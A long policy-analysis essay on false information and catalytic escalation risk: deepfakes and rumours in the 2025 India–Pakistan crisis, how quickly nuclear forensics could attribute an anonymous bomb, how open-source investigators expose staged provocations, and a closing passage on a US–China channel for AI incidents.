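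The deepfake that mattered most showed Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani military's chief spokesman. Someone had altered footage from 2024 so that he appeared to admit that Pakistan had lost two fighter jets. It appeared on 8 May 2025, when he was giving regular briefings on the fighting, so the setting looked plausible. An Indian television channel and several well-known commentators shared it.

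X relies on Community Notes, short corrections that its users write and rate. The table lists six of the most viewed falsehoods. The stadium figure comes from *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025), a study for the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a Washington think tank. The other figures come from ISD.

| False item | Views on X | Community Note |
|---|---|---|
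| AI image of a stadium in Rawalpindi in ruins | 9.6 million | None |
| Philadelphia crash shown as Karachi port | 2.9 million | Within 40 minutes |
| Video-game clip posted by a Pakistani government account | 2.4 million | After more than 20 hours |
| Text post saying Karachi port was in ashes | 2 million | None |
| Deepfake of Chaudhry, most viewed copy | 824,800 | None |
| Deepfake of Donald Trump threatening to erase Pakistan | 793,300 | Within 24 hours |

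X also labelled every copy of the Trump video as manipulated. ISD suggests that Chaudhry was too little known for users or detection software to be sure whether a video of him was real. But in a regional crisis, the other side's officers would take the words of a military spokesman like him seriously.

### How much of it was AI?

Most of the false material was old or unrelated to the conflict. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking organisation, published 101 fact-checks in May 2025, of which 69 concerned the conflict, according to its *Recycled Footage And AI Fueled Operation Sindoor Disinfo* (2025). About 64 per cent of the 101 dealt with old or unrelated material, and 13 per cent with AI. Both sides often used footage from Gaza. Real footage of an explosion can be posted with a new caption in seconds, and it has none of the odd lip movements that can expose an AI-generated video.

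Khan, Raj and Khan collected 1,200 misleading posts from several platforms. Of the 437 on X, 179 came from verified accounts and only 73, or 17 per cent, carried a Community Note. In a later Pakistani study, *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms*, Khan, Khan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1,100 posts, most from Indian accounts. Every post the researchers had recorded on X was still online more than a year after the fighting.

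These samples cannot show how common false information was, because the researchers went looking for it. The two large studies are also not independent, since the Center supplied the Pakistani team with its Indian data. India has about six times as many people as Pakistan, which may account for some of the imbalance. View counts measure how often a post appeared on a screen, not whether anyone believed it.

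AI's share of the false information may have grown since the 2025 crisis. The Quint's *How Pakistan-Linked Accounts Are Running a Disinformation Campaign Against India* describes 16 false claims that the Indian news site debunked over two months after the crisis, ten of which involved AI-generated videos. This sample is very small and covers only one side. ABP Live's *Fake AI Videos, Deepfakes* reports that in November 2026 Indian intelligence agencies alleged that a network run from Pakistan was using fake Indian identities to spread deepfakes of senior officers. The agencies have an interest in making that allegation. One video, in which a general seemed to call Pakistan's forces superior, drew about 45,000 views, far fewer than the biggest fakes of 2025.

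### Governments and volunteers

Some of the falsehoods came from the state. The Stimson Center judged that Pakistan's government had made many claims it could not support, including an apparently fictitious one that Indian missiles had fallen short and landed near the Indian city of Amritsar. Khawaja Asif, the defence minister who had believed the AWD News story in 2016, again relied on the internet. When CNN asked him for proof that Pakistan had shot down five Indian jets, he replied that it was "all over social media", according to India Today NE's *Pakistan launches disinformation blitz after India's 'Operation Sindoor' success*. The outlet is partisan, but the interview was public. Social media posts were weak evidence for his claim about the jets, though it was closer to the truth than they gave reason to expect.

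The Indian government made fewer unsupported claims and didn't confirm its losses until almost a month after the fighting began. Its politicians were less careful. BOOM found that the ruling party, the BJP, had shared footage of Iranian missiles hitting an Israeli air base as if it showed Indian strikes. Khan, Raj and Khan record that a cabinet minister, Kiren Rijiju, shared a report of the Karachi attack illustrated with a picture of a 2023 naval drill.

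Volunteers spread much of the rest of the false information, and some were proud of it. One Indian social media account with over 400,000 followers told them to amplify any news that damaged Pakistan, true or false, and to bury news that hurt India. Article 14's *In India-Pakistan conflict, the right wing owns, justifies, tells everyone to spread* quotes another account that praised people who spread such stories as the "electronic warfare arm of the motherland". Neither account is known to have taken orders from the government. Television channels had a commercial reason to join in, because reports that a capital has been captured attract viewers.

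The distinction matters for ending a crisis because a government can correct its own statement, as Pakistan's spokesman did within hours over the second pilot in 2019, but it can't withdraw a rumour that thousands of people are spreading for their own reasons. BASIC, the British think tank that published McClafferty's study, also published a commentary arguing that events in 2025 disrupted official control of information more than earlier crises did. Outsiders often can't tell the two kinds of falsehood apart. Seerat Khan and colleagues warn that public data seldom show who is behind accounts that appear to act together.

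### Blocking and correcting

India told X to block over 8,000 accounts. X disagreed with the order but complied, saying its staff in India could otherwise go to prison. India also banned over a dozen YouTube channels from Pakistan, some run by news outlets. The Wire, an Indian news site, and several Kashmiri outlets and journalists were among those blocked, according to *India's media wages a war of propaganda against Pakistan* by TRT World, a Turkish state broadcaster sympathetic to Pakistan. Prateek Waghre, an Indian technology researcher cited by Columbia Journalism Review, argued that such restrictions encourage false stories by cutting people off from reliable reporting.

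The Indian government's fact-checking unit rebutted more than 60 claims. According to Arab News' *No truce in India-Pakistan disinformation war*, many of these concerned supposed Pakistani victories, so the unit was largely correcting claims from the other side. Pakistan lifted its long-standing ban on X, which media in both countries described as meant to counter India's version of events.

TikTok and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, eventually took down much of the material that Seerat Khan and colleagues had recorded. But posts from established Indian news channels usually stayed up, while posts by individuals were more likely to come down once someone reported them. This was nearly the opposite of what was needed, because a rumour about Karachi became far more believable once a familiar newsreader had repeated it.

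### Was an outside party involved?

Nobody has shown that an outsider ran a significant information campaign in the 2019 crisis. The networks that Facebook removed that April came from India and Pakistan.

In 2025 China had a stake in the outcome because Pakistan was fighting with Chinese aircraft and missiles. *The Great Wall of Propaganda*, by the Indian monitoring group DFRAC, alleges a coordinated Chinese campaign to present India as the aggressor. In July 2025 French officials told the Associated Press that Chinese defence attachés had used the battle to discourage other countries from buying the Rafale, the French fighter that India flies. Researchers in France also found more than 1,000 new social media accounts praising Chinese technology, though the officials could not link the posts directly to Beijing. China denied the accusation.

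If the French were right, China was an outsider that exploited the fighting to sell aircraft, which is different from provoking it, and China didn't need a longer war to sell them. The gunmen at Pahalgam fit the role of catalyst better, but they used a massacre rather than false information, and India retaliated against Pakistan because it believed Pakistan had sponsored them.

### Did a falsehood change any decision?

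India's most important decision in the 2025 crisis was to strike on 7 May, fifteen days after a real massacre and a day or two before the best-known falsehoods appeared. That order of events is weak support for the headline of a Guardian report, reposted by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, which said social media lies had "fuelled a rush to war". The Indian government had also used force after attacks in 2016 and 2019. According to the Stimson Center paper, the debate after Pahalgam was about the form and scale of India's response, because most observers assumed there would be one.

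The three days after the strikes are harder to judge. Falsehoods and fighting increased together, and one could have made the other worse. Khan, Raj and Khan conclude that disinformation pushed leaders into more rigid positions, but they don't identify a decision that it changed. Tech Policy Press' *The Information Crisis That Brought India and Pakistan to the Brink*, by one of the Center's researchers, makes a similar argument about lost chances for diplomacy, also without a documented case. In Hindi's *Pal* (2025), a university news item, the social media scholar Joyojeet Pal warns that online anger can force a government to act. These conjectures are reasonable, but nobody has measured the pressure, and Seerat Khan and colleagues say they did not try to estimate the effect on public opinion.

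Both governments stopped fighting within two days of the wildest broadcasts, despite any pressure to continue. After Vikram Misri, India's foreign secretary, announced the ceasefire, nationalists abused him and his family online until he locked his X account, but the ceasefire went ahead. Some of them had presumably heard that Pakistan was collapsing and could not see why India would stop. McClafferty counts face-saving stories among the things that helped both sides step back, and false reports of victory may have contributed to those stories. The same broadcast may have made some viewers want more war while satisfying others that the war was won.

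In her account, the fighting grew so intense because both sides took greater risks with conventional weapons, thinking they could control escalation and seeing little reason to use nuclear weapons first. This explanation does not depend on fabricated news, and both sides could have been badly wrong in those beliefs even without deepfakes.

The documented effects are on ordinary people. South Asian Voices describes a student in Delhi who panicked when television reported a strike on her home town in Kashmir, and residents of Karachi who were frightened by footage of an attack that never happened. After Pakistani shelling in the Indian district of Poonch killed a teacher, Qari Mohammad Iqbal, several Indian channels called him a terrorist, and the local police had to deny it.

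Most of these stories probably didn't mislead the people in charge, because those people could check the facts. India's leaders knew whether their navy had attacked Karachi, and Pakistan's leaders could telephone the port. Leaders could also check a rumour on 12 May, backed by a forged government letter, that radiation was leaking in Pakistan. A minister may still have acted on a false report and never admitted it. Cabinet records are closed, and former officials have little reason to tell an interviewer that they believed footage from a video game.

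The coup story was more dangerous in this respect. Indian officials could not have been certain where General Munir was, and they might have acted rashly if they believed that nobody controlled Pakistan's army or its nuclear weapons. By then, though, Indian news channels were reporting a disaster in Pakistan every few minutes, whether or not one had occurred. One more such report had a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it should hardly have changed the mind of anyone paying attention. A genuine warning on the same channels would also have been easy to ignore.

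## If a nuclear bomb exploded anonymously, how soon could its maker be identified?

If a nuclear bomb destroyed a city and nobody claimed responsibility, investigators would have to find out what had exploded, where its nuclear material came from and who had used the bomb. Pakistan's leaders could check a rumour about Karachi by telephone in May 2025, but a call would be little help here.

If the bomb arrived on a missile, the early warning system would normally show where the missile came from, so a smuggled bomb would be harder to trace. Nuclear forensics, the analysis of nuclear material or bomb debris, can establish what exploded and narrow down the source of the material. Finding out who used the bomb also takes intelligence and police work.

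### Was the explosion nuclear?

If a bomb exploded in a city, confirming that it was nuclear would be the easy part. *Nuclear Forensics*, a 2008 report that the American Physical Society (APS) produced jointly with the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), estimates that this would take an hour or less, using the damage, seismic readings and radiation. A bomb that mostly failed might take longer to recognise.

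Distant sensors can help. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces a double flash, because the shock wave briefly hides the fireball and then thins enough for the light to shine through again. Satellites look for this pattern, while other instruments detect vibrations in the ground and sea or radioactive particles in the air.

At least one event that these sensors detected remains unexplained. On 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic or the Indian Ocean. That October, a CIA-sponsored panel of scientists found the signals consistent with a nuclear explosion, according to documents that Burr and Cohen published in *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (2016). In 1980 a White House panel disagreed. The satellite's two light sensors had recorded different strengths for the second flash, as Wright and De Geer explain in *The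 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (2017). The panel thought a small meteoroid had probably hit the satellite and knocked off debris that reflected sunlight.

American aircraft looked for radioactive debris and found none, but underwater microphones had picked up sounds typical of a nuclear explosion at sea. In a second paper with the same main title, De Geer and Wright (2018) argued that iodine-131 in Australian sheep also supported a small nuclear test. Half of any iodine-131 decays in about eight days, so the sheep must have taken it in recently. Space.com's *The Vela Incident* describes a 2022 study in which satellite data recorded about 17 minutes after the flash seemed to show that a shock wave had disturbed the ozone layer.

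Jimmy Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested a bomb. Israel has never confirmed it, and Cohen and Burr report in *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery* that American agencies never agreed on a cause. A test now looks more likely than a meteoroid because the sounds, the iodine and the ozone data all support it, though researchers reconstructed much of this evidence from old records. An unexplained flash over an empty ocean would do little for a catalyst, since it gives nobody a reason to retaliate.

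### Where did the material come from?

The heat of an explosion turns a bomb into gas, which condenses on dust. Some of the dust falls to the ground downwind, and some drifts away in a cloud that aircraft can sample. The crater is too radioactive to enter at first. APS and AAAS estimated that a few hundred nanograms of debris, about a billionth of the total, is enough for a laboratory to work with. Teams need several samples because some elements condense sooner than others, which can make a single sample unrepresentative.

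Much of the laboratory work involves measuring isotopes, forms of an element whose atoms differ in mass. The isotopes show whether the bomb used uranium or plutonium. They can also show how enriched the uranium was, or what sort of reactor made the plutonium and how long the plutonium stayed in it. Impurities may point to a particular mine or industrial process.

A plutonium bomb would leave fewer suspects than one made from highly enriched uranium. In 2008, seven countries were known to have exploded a plutonium bomb and six more had enough plutonium to make one, but over 40 had enough highly enriched uranium. Several have since given up their uranium.

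Radioactive decay can show when a plant last purified the material. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, with half of it gone in about 14.3 years. Purifying plutonium removes the americium, so the count starts again from zero. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, the age in years is roughly

t = 14.3 × ln(1 + R) / ln 2.

A sample with 62 americium atoms for every 100 of plutonium-241 would have been purified about ten years earlier, so investigators could rule out any country that purified no plutonium around that time. If the sample came from debris, they would first have to correct for changes caused by the explosion.

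Weapons designers can also use computer models to infer the bomb's design from its debris. A crude design might suggest that an armed group built it, while a sophisticated one would almost certainly mean that a state did.

All of this evidence is less specific than a fingerprint. According to APS and AAAS, the differences between materials would usually let investigators rule broad classes of sources in or out. How much further they could narrow the source would depend on which samples they had for comparison.

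### From hours to months

The table gives the 2008 estimates.

| Finding | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| The explosion was nuclear | An hour or less |
| The fuel was uranium, plutonium or both | Hours to days |
| Isotopes in the fuel | Several days after a laboratory receives samples |
| Age and production history of the material | A week to months |
| Design of the bomb | Weeks to months |

These times depend on trained people reaching the debris quickly and getting it to a laboratory. The findings would arrive a few at a time, and scientists would probably have to revise some of them. APS and AAAS expected political leaders to face days to months of uncertainty.

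Governments have retaliated for much smaller attacks within that time. India bombed Pakistan 12 days after the Pulwama attack in 2019 and 15 days after the Pahalgam attack in 2025. The United States began bombing Afghanistan 26 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. On the 2008 timetable, a government that waited two weeks would probably know what the bomb's fuel was made of but might not know the bomb's design or where the fuel had been produced.

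Later reviews suggest that the work has become faster, but the table can't be updated from them. The National Research Council's *Nuclear Forensics* (2010) still described the timeline as longer than desired. It also noted that the laboratories had achieved their results in exercises with advance notice and relatively good data. Some of the quicker techniques from the years of nuclear testing were no longer usable because they broke modern health and safety rules.

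The next review, the National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021), found that the timeline had improved. The Air Force centre that monitors foreign nuclear tests had reviewed its tasks with its laboratories and found some that they could do at the same time. The full report is restricted, and the public version omits some specifics.

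Laboratories in different countries also compare their methods in exercises run by the Nuclear Forensics International Technical Working Group. Each laboratory analyses samples of the same material and reports after 24 hours, one week and two months. The exercises are a useful test of accuracy, but they have mainly used intact material, which keeps its original chemical and physical form. A laboratory that does well with a piece of uranium metal may still struggle with a few specks of fallout.

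### Missing samples, staff and practice

A laboratory can describe debris without outside help, but it needs something to compare the debris with to link it to a country. The National Research Council saw three main obstacles to an international database of nuclear materials. Governments would choose what to share, and some of what they shared might be wrong, by mistake or on purpose. The database might also contradict American records, which would make it harder for Washington to convince other countries of its conclusions.

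A government with a secret weapons programme has the least reason to provide samples, though its material may be what investigators most need to recognise. In 2021 the National Academies proposed a programme to collect and study more foreign material. They said a complete worldwide collection was impossible but unnecessary, because understanding better how each production method affects the material could fill some of the gaps.

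Even American agencies did not fully share their data with one another. Officials repeatedly told the 2021 committee that "the walls would come down" in an emergency. The committee thought it was a mistake to rely on this without practising it on the real systems.

There were also too few specialists. In 2008 about 35 to 50 scientists worked on nuclear forensics in the American national laboratories, at least ten fewer than routine work required. An emergency would have needed two to three times as many, and some would have been called away to search for a second bomb. A fellowship programme later trained new specialists, but the Department of Homeland Security stopped recruiting for it in 2015, partly, it said, because one graduate had failed to find a job in the field.

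Funding for the American programme rose until 2016. The first Trump administration then turned its attention from nuclear terrorism to competition with Russia and China, and nuclear forensics lost priority in several departments. In January 2021 a presidential memorandum began moving the coordinating role to the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, a change the committee welcomed.

Most of these problems would delay investigators. That matters a great deal if a government is deciding whether to retaliate, because a catalyst only has to stay hidden until the victim has struck someone else.

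### Finding the attackers through intelligence

Some scholars think the debate pays too much attention to laboratory analysis. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, Lieber and Press (2013) concluded that a state could not hand a bomb to an armed group and remain anonymous, because investigators would find the group and then its sponsor.

Nobody has carried out a nuclear terrorist attack, so a study described in The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism?* used data on more than 18,000 conventional ones between 1998 and 2008. The deadlier the attack, the more often the perpetrators were identified. They were identified in 40 per cent of attacks that killed fewer than five people and 73 per cent of those that killed more than 100. For attacks that killed ten or more people on the territory of the United States or a major ally, the figure was 97 per cent, or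 36 out of 37.

The Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* explains that these results usually came from intercepted calls, informants, ordinary detective work and tips from allies. Replying to readers of a blog post, *The Sham of All Fears*, Press pointed out that the United States had firmly attributed the 2001 attacks to al-Qaeda well before the group claimed them. The evidence had been scattered and ambiguous before the attacks, but it became compelling once investigators knew what to look for. He expected an even greater effort after a nuclear attack.

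Lieber and Press thought identifying the group's sponsor would be even easier, because a government would entrust a nuclear bomb only to a group it had worked with for years, and investigators would already know about most such relationships. By their count, most groups had only one or two sponsors, and Pakistan was the only state sponsor of terrorism with a nuclear weapon or enough material to make one.

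This is a good argument against trying to hide behind terrorists, since a leader who fears retaliation has little reason to gamble on a secret that is likely to come out. It is less reassuring about a catalyst, partly because the rates do not show how long attribution took. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Suspicion first fell on a Palestinian group with links to Iran and Syria, and the United States and Britain did not charge two Libyans until November 1991. Lockerbie would count as a successful attribution, but a government that had retaliated in the first months might have bombed the wrong country.

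The rates also depend on the attributions being correct. The database would count an undetected false-flag attack as solved, with the wrong perpetrator listed. Such cases are probably rare, since most terrorists want the credit or make little effort to blame anyone else. For the same reason, though, ordinary terrorism is a poor guide to how well investigators would do against someone who planned to mislead them.

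The 97 per cent figure also comes from a small sample. With 36 successes in 37 cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be as low as 86 per cent. The figure reflects the work of intelligence services in the United States and its closest allies, so the 73 per cent rate for the deadliest attacks worldwide may be a better guide for other countries.

### Replies to Lieber and Press

Critics mostly accepted that a government would be unlikely to give terrorists a bomb, but thought terrorists could get one in other ways. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued in *New Study Downplays Threat of "Nuclear Handoff," But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) that theft was the more realistic danger. The world then had about 1.39 million kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and the records were imprecise enough that a bomb's worth could go missing unnoticed. Leah (2013), in *Article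 Review 25*, found the main argument convincing but objected that the material might come from an individual such as A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist whose network sold nuclear technology abroad.

There is some evidence that nuclear material leaks onto the black market. APS and AAAS reported that governments had seized more than 17 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 400 grams of plutonium over about 15 years. Comparisons with drug smuggling suggested that this was a small part of the total, though nobody knows how large the total is.

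A reader of the blog post raised a harder case, in which part of a state's security service acts on its own. The government might then escape the worst punishment by blaming a few expendable officials. Press answered with an imaginary Iranian adviser who proposes giving two bombs to Hezbollah and later claiming that a rogue commander stole them. Press predicted that the adviser would be hanged, because no leader would risk his country on the chance that his enemies would believe the story.

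That is probably right about a guilty leader. But a leader whose bomb or material really had been stolen would have to tell the same story to the same enemies, who would have little more reason to believe it than if the leader were guilty.

An earlier article, *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007), warned against basing deterrence on a threat to retaliate against whichever state's material was found in a bomb. It supported better forensics but described the prospects for deterrence as uncertain.

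### A bomb made from stolen material

Suppose A steals nuclear material from C and uses it in a bomb that destroys one of B's cities. B's laboratories correctly trace the material to C, which could lead B to attack an innocent country. This is the danger in Ayson's scenario, where American investigators trace a terrorist bomb to Russian stocks.

Invented figures show how this could happen. Before the laboratory report arrives, B's leaders think there is a 30 per cent chance that C's government ordered the attack, a 10 per cent chance that someone else used material stolen from C, and a 60 per cent chance that the material came from elsewhere. The report then rules out every source except C.

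| Explanation | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| C's government ordered the attack | 30 per cent | 75 per cent |
| Someone else used material stolen from C | 10 per cent | 25 per cent |
| The material came from another country | 60 per cent | 0 per cent |

B's leaders are now much more confident that C is guilty. But they still think an order from C's government is three times as likely as a theft, as they did before the report, because the debris would look the same either way. Only other evidence, such as an intercepted message, a confession or a record of the theft, can show which happened.

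The 2001 anthrax attacks show how long this can take. That autumn, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and some officials and commentators suspected Iraq. Genetic tests eventually led the FBI to a flask at an American army laboratory, but many people had access to its contents. Investigators publicly named their suspect, a scientist at the laboratory, only in 2008, after he had killed himself. Experts who reviewed the evidence in 2011 concluded that the science alone could not prove where the anthrax had come from.

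A government whose city had just been destroyed would not wait seven years. APS and AAAS warned that political pressure could lead to a "mistaken or opportunistic" identification of the source. Even a government that correctly identifies its attacker can use the attack to justify action against another country. The United States knew within days that al-Qaeda was behind the 2001 attacks, but fear that Iraq might arm terrorists helped justify the 2003 invasion. Iraq had played no part in the attacks and had no nuclear weapons.

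The same methods can also clear a suspect. If B has good enough samples of C's material and the debris doesn't match them, B has a strong reason not to attack C. The National Academies gave preventing a war against the wrong party as one reason to fund nuclear forensics. The results may still come too late. B could probably wait for them safely, but its leaders might not feel able to if they expected more explosions or were already in a crisis with C.

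Other countries could check B's conclusion, because fallout crosses borders and many laboratories could collect some. These checks would make it harder for B to invent a match, though they would help less if B had no advanced laboratory of its own. The United States can offer its laboratories to a government that asks, but India or Pakistan would then have to choose whether to rely on another country's analysis when deciding about war.

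C's best defence would be to have reported the theft before the explosion. But threatening to punish states for attacks with their stolen material could discourage them from reporting thefts. Leah recalls that the political scientist Graham Allison asked in 2008 whether leaders would guard their weapons better if they expected to be held responsible for stolen ones. They might well, but a government that kept a theft secret would have little evidence to show B if the material turned up in a bomb.

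## Can a staged provocation be exposed before leaders act on it?

On 18 February 2022 Denis Pushilin, the leader of the Russian-backed separatists in Donetsk, said in a video that Ukraine was about to attack, so he was evacuating civilians to Russia that day. The video's metadata on Telegram, a messaging app, showed that it had been uploaded two days earlier. The Moscow Times (2022) reported the discrepancy on 21 February. Journalists could find it without laboratory work, whereas analysing the debris of a nuclear bomb could take months.

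### What a video can reveal

Open-source investigators use publicly available material such as social media posts, maps and commercial satellite images. They find where a video was filmed by matching its buildings, road signs and hills to images of known places, a technique called geolocation. One staged video appeared to show Ukrainian soldiers harassing a woman. The men spoke Ukrainian and seemed to wear Ukrainian uniforms, but geolocation placed the scene far behind the front line, in territory that Russia controlled, according to *How Online Investigators Proved Video of Ukrainian Soldiers Harassing Woman was Staged* (2023), by the online investigations group Bellingcat.

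Shadows can help to show when someone filmed a scene. If a lamp post has height h and its shadow has length s, the sun's angle above the horizon is a, where

tan a = h / s.

In Donetsk in mid-February, the sun never rises above about 30 degrees, so a post's shadow on level ground is at least 1.7 times as long as the post is tall. If a video said to be filmed there then shows a shadow only as long as the post's height, it was filmed somewhere else or at another time of year.

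Investigators look at metadata, the information that a camera or program stores in a file, such as the recording date. Satellite images can confirm damage, though clouds may hide the ground and access depends partly on governments. In March 2025, for example, the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images provided through an American government programme.

The inquiry into Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 used most of these methods. On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed the airliner over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. The people who fired the missile probably mistook the airliner for a Ukrainian military aircraft, so this was not a provocation. Even so, Russia and Ukraine immediately blamed each other.

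Local people had photographed and filmed a Buk missile launcher on a lorry that day. Volunteers matched the shops and junctions in the pictures to a route through separatist territory and estimated the times from shadows. Another video showed the launcher afterwards with a missile missing. Russia's defence ministry said this video came from a Ukrainian-controlled town, but within days volunteers had matched it to a street in separatist-held Luhansk.

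Tracing the launcher to its owner took longer. Bellingcat compared the launcher's dents and markings with those on vehicles in a Russian military convoy, and in November 2014 linked it to a brigade based in Kursk. The official international investigation named the same brigade in May 2018. A Dutch court convicted three men in their absence in November 2022, more than eight years after the attack. The official team was slower partly because it needed evidence that would satisfy a court, such as witness testimony, intercepted calls and missile fragments.

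### The faked attacks of February 2022

Shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine, separatists there published a video that they said came from a dead saboteur. It supposedly showed a foiled attack on chlorine tanks near Horlivka. Bellingcat's *Documenting and Debunking Dubious Footage from Ukraine’s Frontlines* (2022) reported on 23 February that the metadata dated the recording to several days before the supposed attack. Someone had also added explosions to the soundtrack, apparently from a YouTube video of a Finnish military exercise.

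On 22 February the separatists claimed that a Ukrainian roadside bomb had killed three civilians. For *‘Exploiting Cadavers’ and ‘Faked IEDs’* (2022), Bellingcat consulted an explosives expert and a forensic pathologist. Some of the skulls in footage of the scene seemed to have been sliced open, as in an autopsy. Bellingcat concluded that someone had placed corpses there and probably faked the bomb damage. It had questioned the footage before the invasion began on 24 February, but did not publish the experts' findings until 28 February.

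Eliot Higgins, Bellingcat's founder, said in Vice's *The Internet Is Debunking Russian War Propaganda in Real Time* that fact checks that took days or weeks in 2014 now took less than an hour. Checks can be that fast only when the faker is careless. Anyone can alter or remove metadata, and many social media platforms remove it automatically, so a file with nothing suspicious in it may still be fake.

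The method also needs footage, which may not exist if the attack happens at sea or at night. Even when footage exists, it rarely shows who gave the order. Volunteers can accuse the wrong person, as Reddit users did when they identified a missing student as a suspect in the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing.

Exposing the videos did not stop the invasion, because Russia's leaders already wanted a war, as Soviet leaders had when their army shelled Mainila. The case therefore shows how fast investigators can work, but it is weak evidence about whether a government that sincerely believed a fake would change its mind.

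### Publishing secret intelligence

Strategic declassification means publishing secret intelligence to expose or forestall an adversary's plan. The United States did this on 3 February 2022, when it accused Russia of planning to fake a Ukrainian attack as a pretext for invasion. In the *State Department Press Briefing* (2022), spokesman Ned Price said one option was a propaganda video with false explosions and corpses. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *U.S. warns Russia may use fake video as pretext* adds that Russia had allegedly recruited people to stage the attack, and that its military intelligence agency was involved.

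The United States had shared the intelligence with Ukraine and European allies in the preceding days, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Says New Intelligence Shows Russian Plans To Create Pretext*. Michigan Public's *U.S. says Russia is planning a staged attack in Ukraine* (2022) reports that Price said he hoped publishing it would deter Russia from going ahead.

No video that closely matched the description seems to have appeared. Moscow may have cancelled it because of the disclosure or for other reasons, or the intelligence may have been wrong. Outsiders can't easily tell a successful warning from a mistaken one. The separatists presented the corpses on the Horlivka road 19 days later, so the warning didn't end staged attacks, but it probably did make journalists and foreign officials quicker to doubt them.

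Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of planning "staged" video as pretext for Ukraine attack* (2022) reports that Price repeatedly refused to provide public evidence. When he suggested that the declassified statement was itself the evidence, Matt Lee of the Associated Press reminded him of Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction.

In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. His main source was an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had spoken to German intelligence. The Americans invaded and found no such laboratories. In 2011 the defector admitted that he had lied because he wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein. He resembles a catalyst more closely than most people in this history do, although the Bush administration had many other reasons for wanting war.

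Iraq made later American warnings harder to believe, but it was not the only reason French and German officials doubted that Vladimir Putin would order a full invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They had seen American intelligence about Russia's plans, but they also thought invading would be a terrible mistake. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road.

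A government can disclose a plot only if it knows about it. American agencies had watched the Russian state for decades, but they might have no informant in a small armed group that planned one provocation and told few people about it, and might not have intercepted any of its messages.

### The "dirty bomb" allegation

A dirty bomb uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, without a nuclear explosion. On 23 October 2022, Russia's defence minister told his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts by phone that Ukraine might set one off on its own territory. The next day, Russia wrote to the UN about two nuclear sites in Ukraine, according to a report by the UN's nuclear inspectorate, IAEA (2022). The Jerusalem Post reported that some Ukrainian and Western officials suspected Russia was preparing to use a dirty bomb itself and blame Ukraine.

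Ukraine invited inspectors immediately. World Nuclear Association's *Ukraine invites IAEA inspectors to verify nuclear materials* (2022) reports that by 25 October the IAEA had agreed to send them. Inspections began on 31 October, and on 3 November the agency announced that they had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity at three sites, one more than planned. Its director, Rafael Grossi, said in AFP's *No sign of 'undeclared nuclear activities' in Ukraine* (2022) that the results of environmental samples would follow.

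The inspectors could answer within ten days of Russia's letter because Russia had named the sites, and Ukraine controlled them and let the inspectors in. The IAEA also already had the right to inspect Ukraine's nuclear material and knew what should be there. An accusation that named no location would have been much harder to test, since nobody can search a whole country for a device that could fit in a van. In that case, the accused government could only show that its known material was all accounted for.

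### When governments call each other

The heads of military operations in India and Pakistan have had a hotline since 1971, and they used it to agree the ceasefire in May 2025. Officers normally use it every week, so each side knows whom to expect at the other end. The hoax caller in 2008 impersonated a minister on an ordinary telephone. A stranger would find that much harder to do on a line like this.

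A military hotline helps only if both sides use it. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. It killed nobody, but Pakistani officers could not have known its purpose while it was in the air. India publicly acknowledged the accident two days later, and Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately. After India's strikes of 7 May 2025, General Rajiv Ghai, who was in charge of the Indian end of the hotline, tried to explain them to his Pakistani counterpart. He said that Pakistan brusquely turned down his request and warned of a severe response. The hotline became useful again three days later, when both governments were ready to stop fighting.

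The United States and China are trying to create a communication channel for AI incidents. Talks in Switzerland in 2024 went badly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), because the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as theoretical and wanted to discuss American export controls. The two governments still agreed that November to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. Interest in a channel revived in May 2026, after the AI company Anthropic developed Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities.

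The White House announced the channel on 25 September 2026, and Beijing confirmed it the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which also set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, also reports a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, with few details.

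The governments still had to decide what counted as an incident. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists other open questions, such as how soon a government must report an incident, what information it must share and what happens if it fails to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found on 17 November that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

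After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. Taiwan's UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next dialogue would take place on 27 November. Any rules for the channel settled at that meeting were not widely known by early December. On 1 December China accused Washington of smearing its business environment, but the two presidents still expected to meet in Miami later that month, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*.

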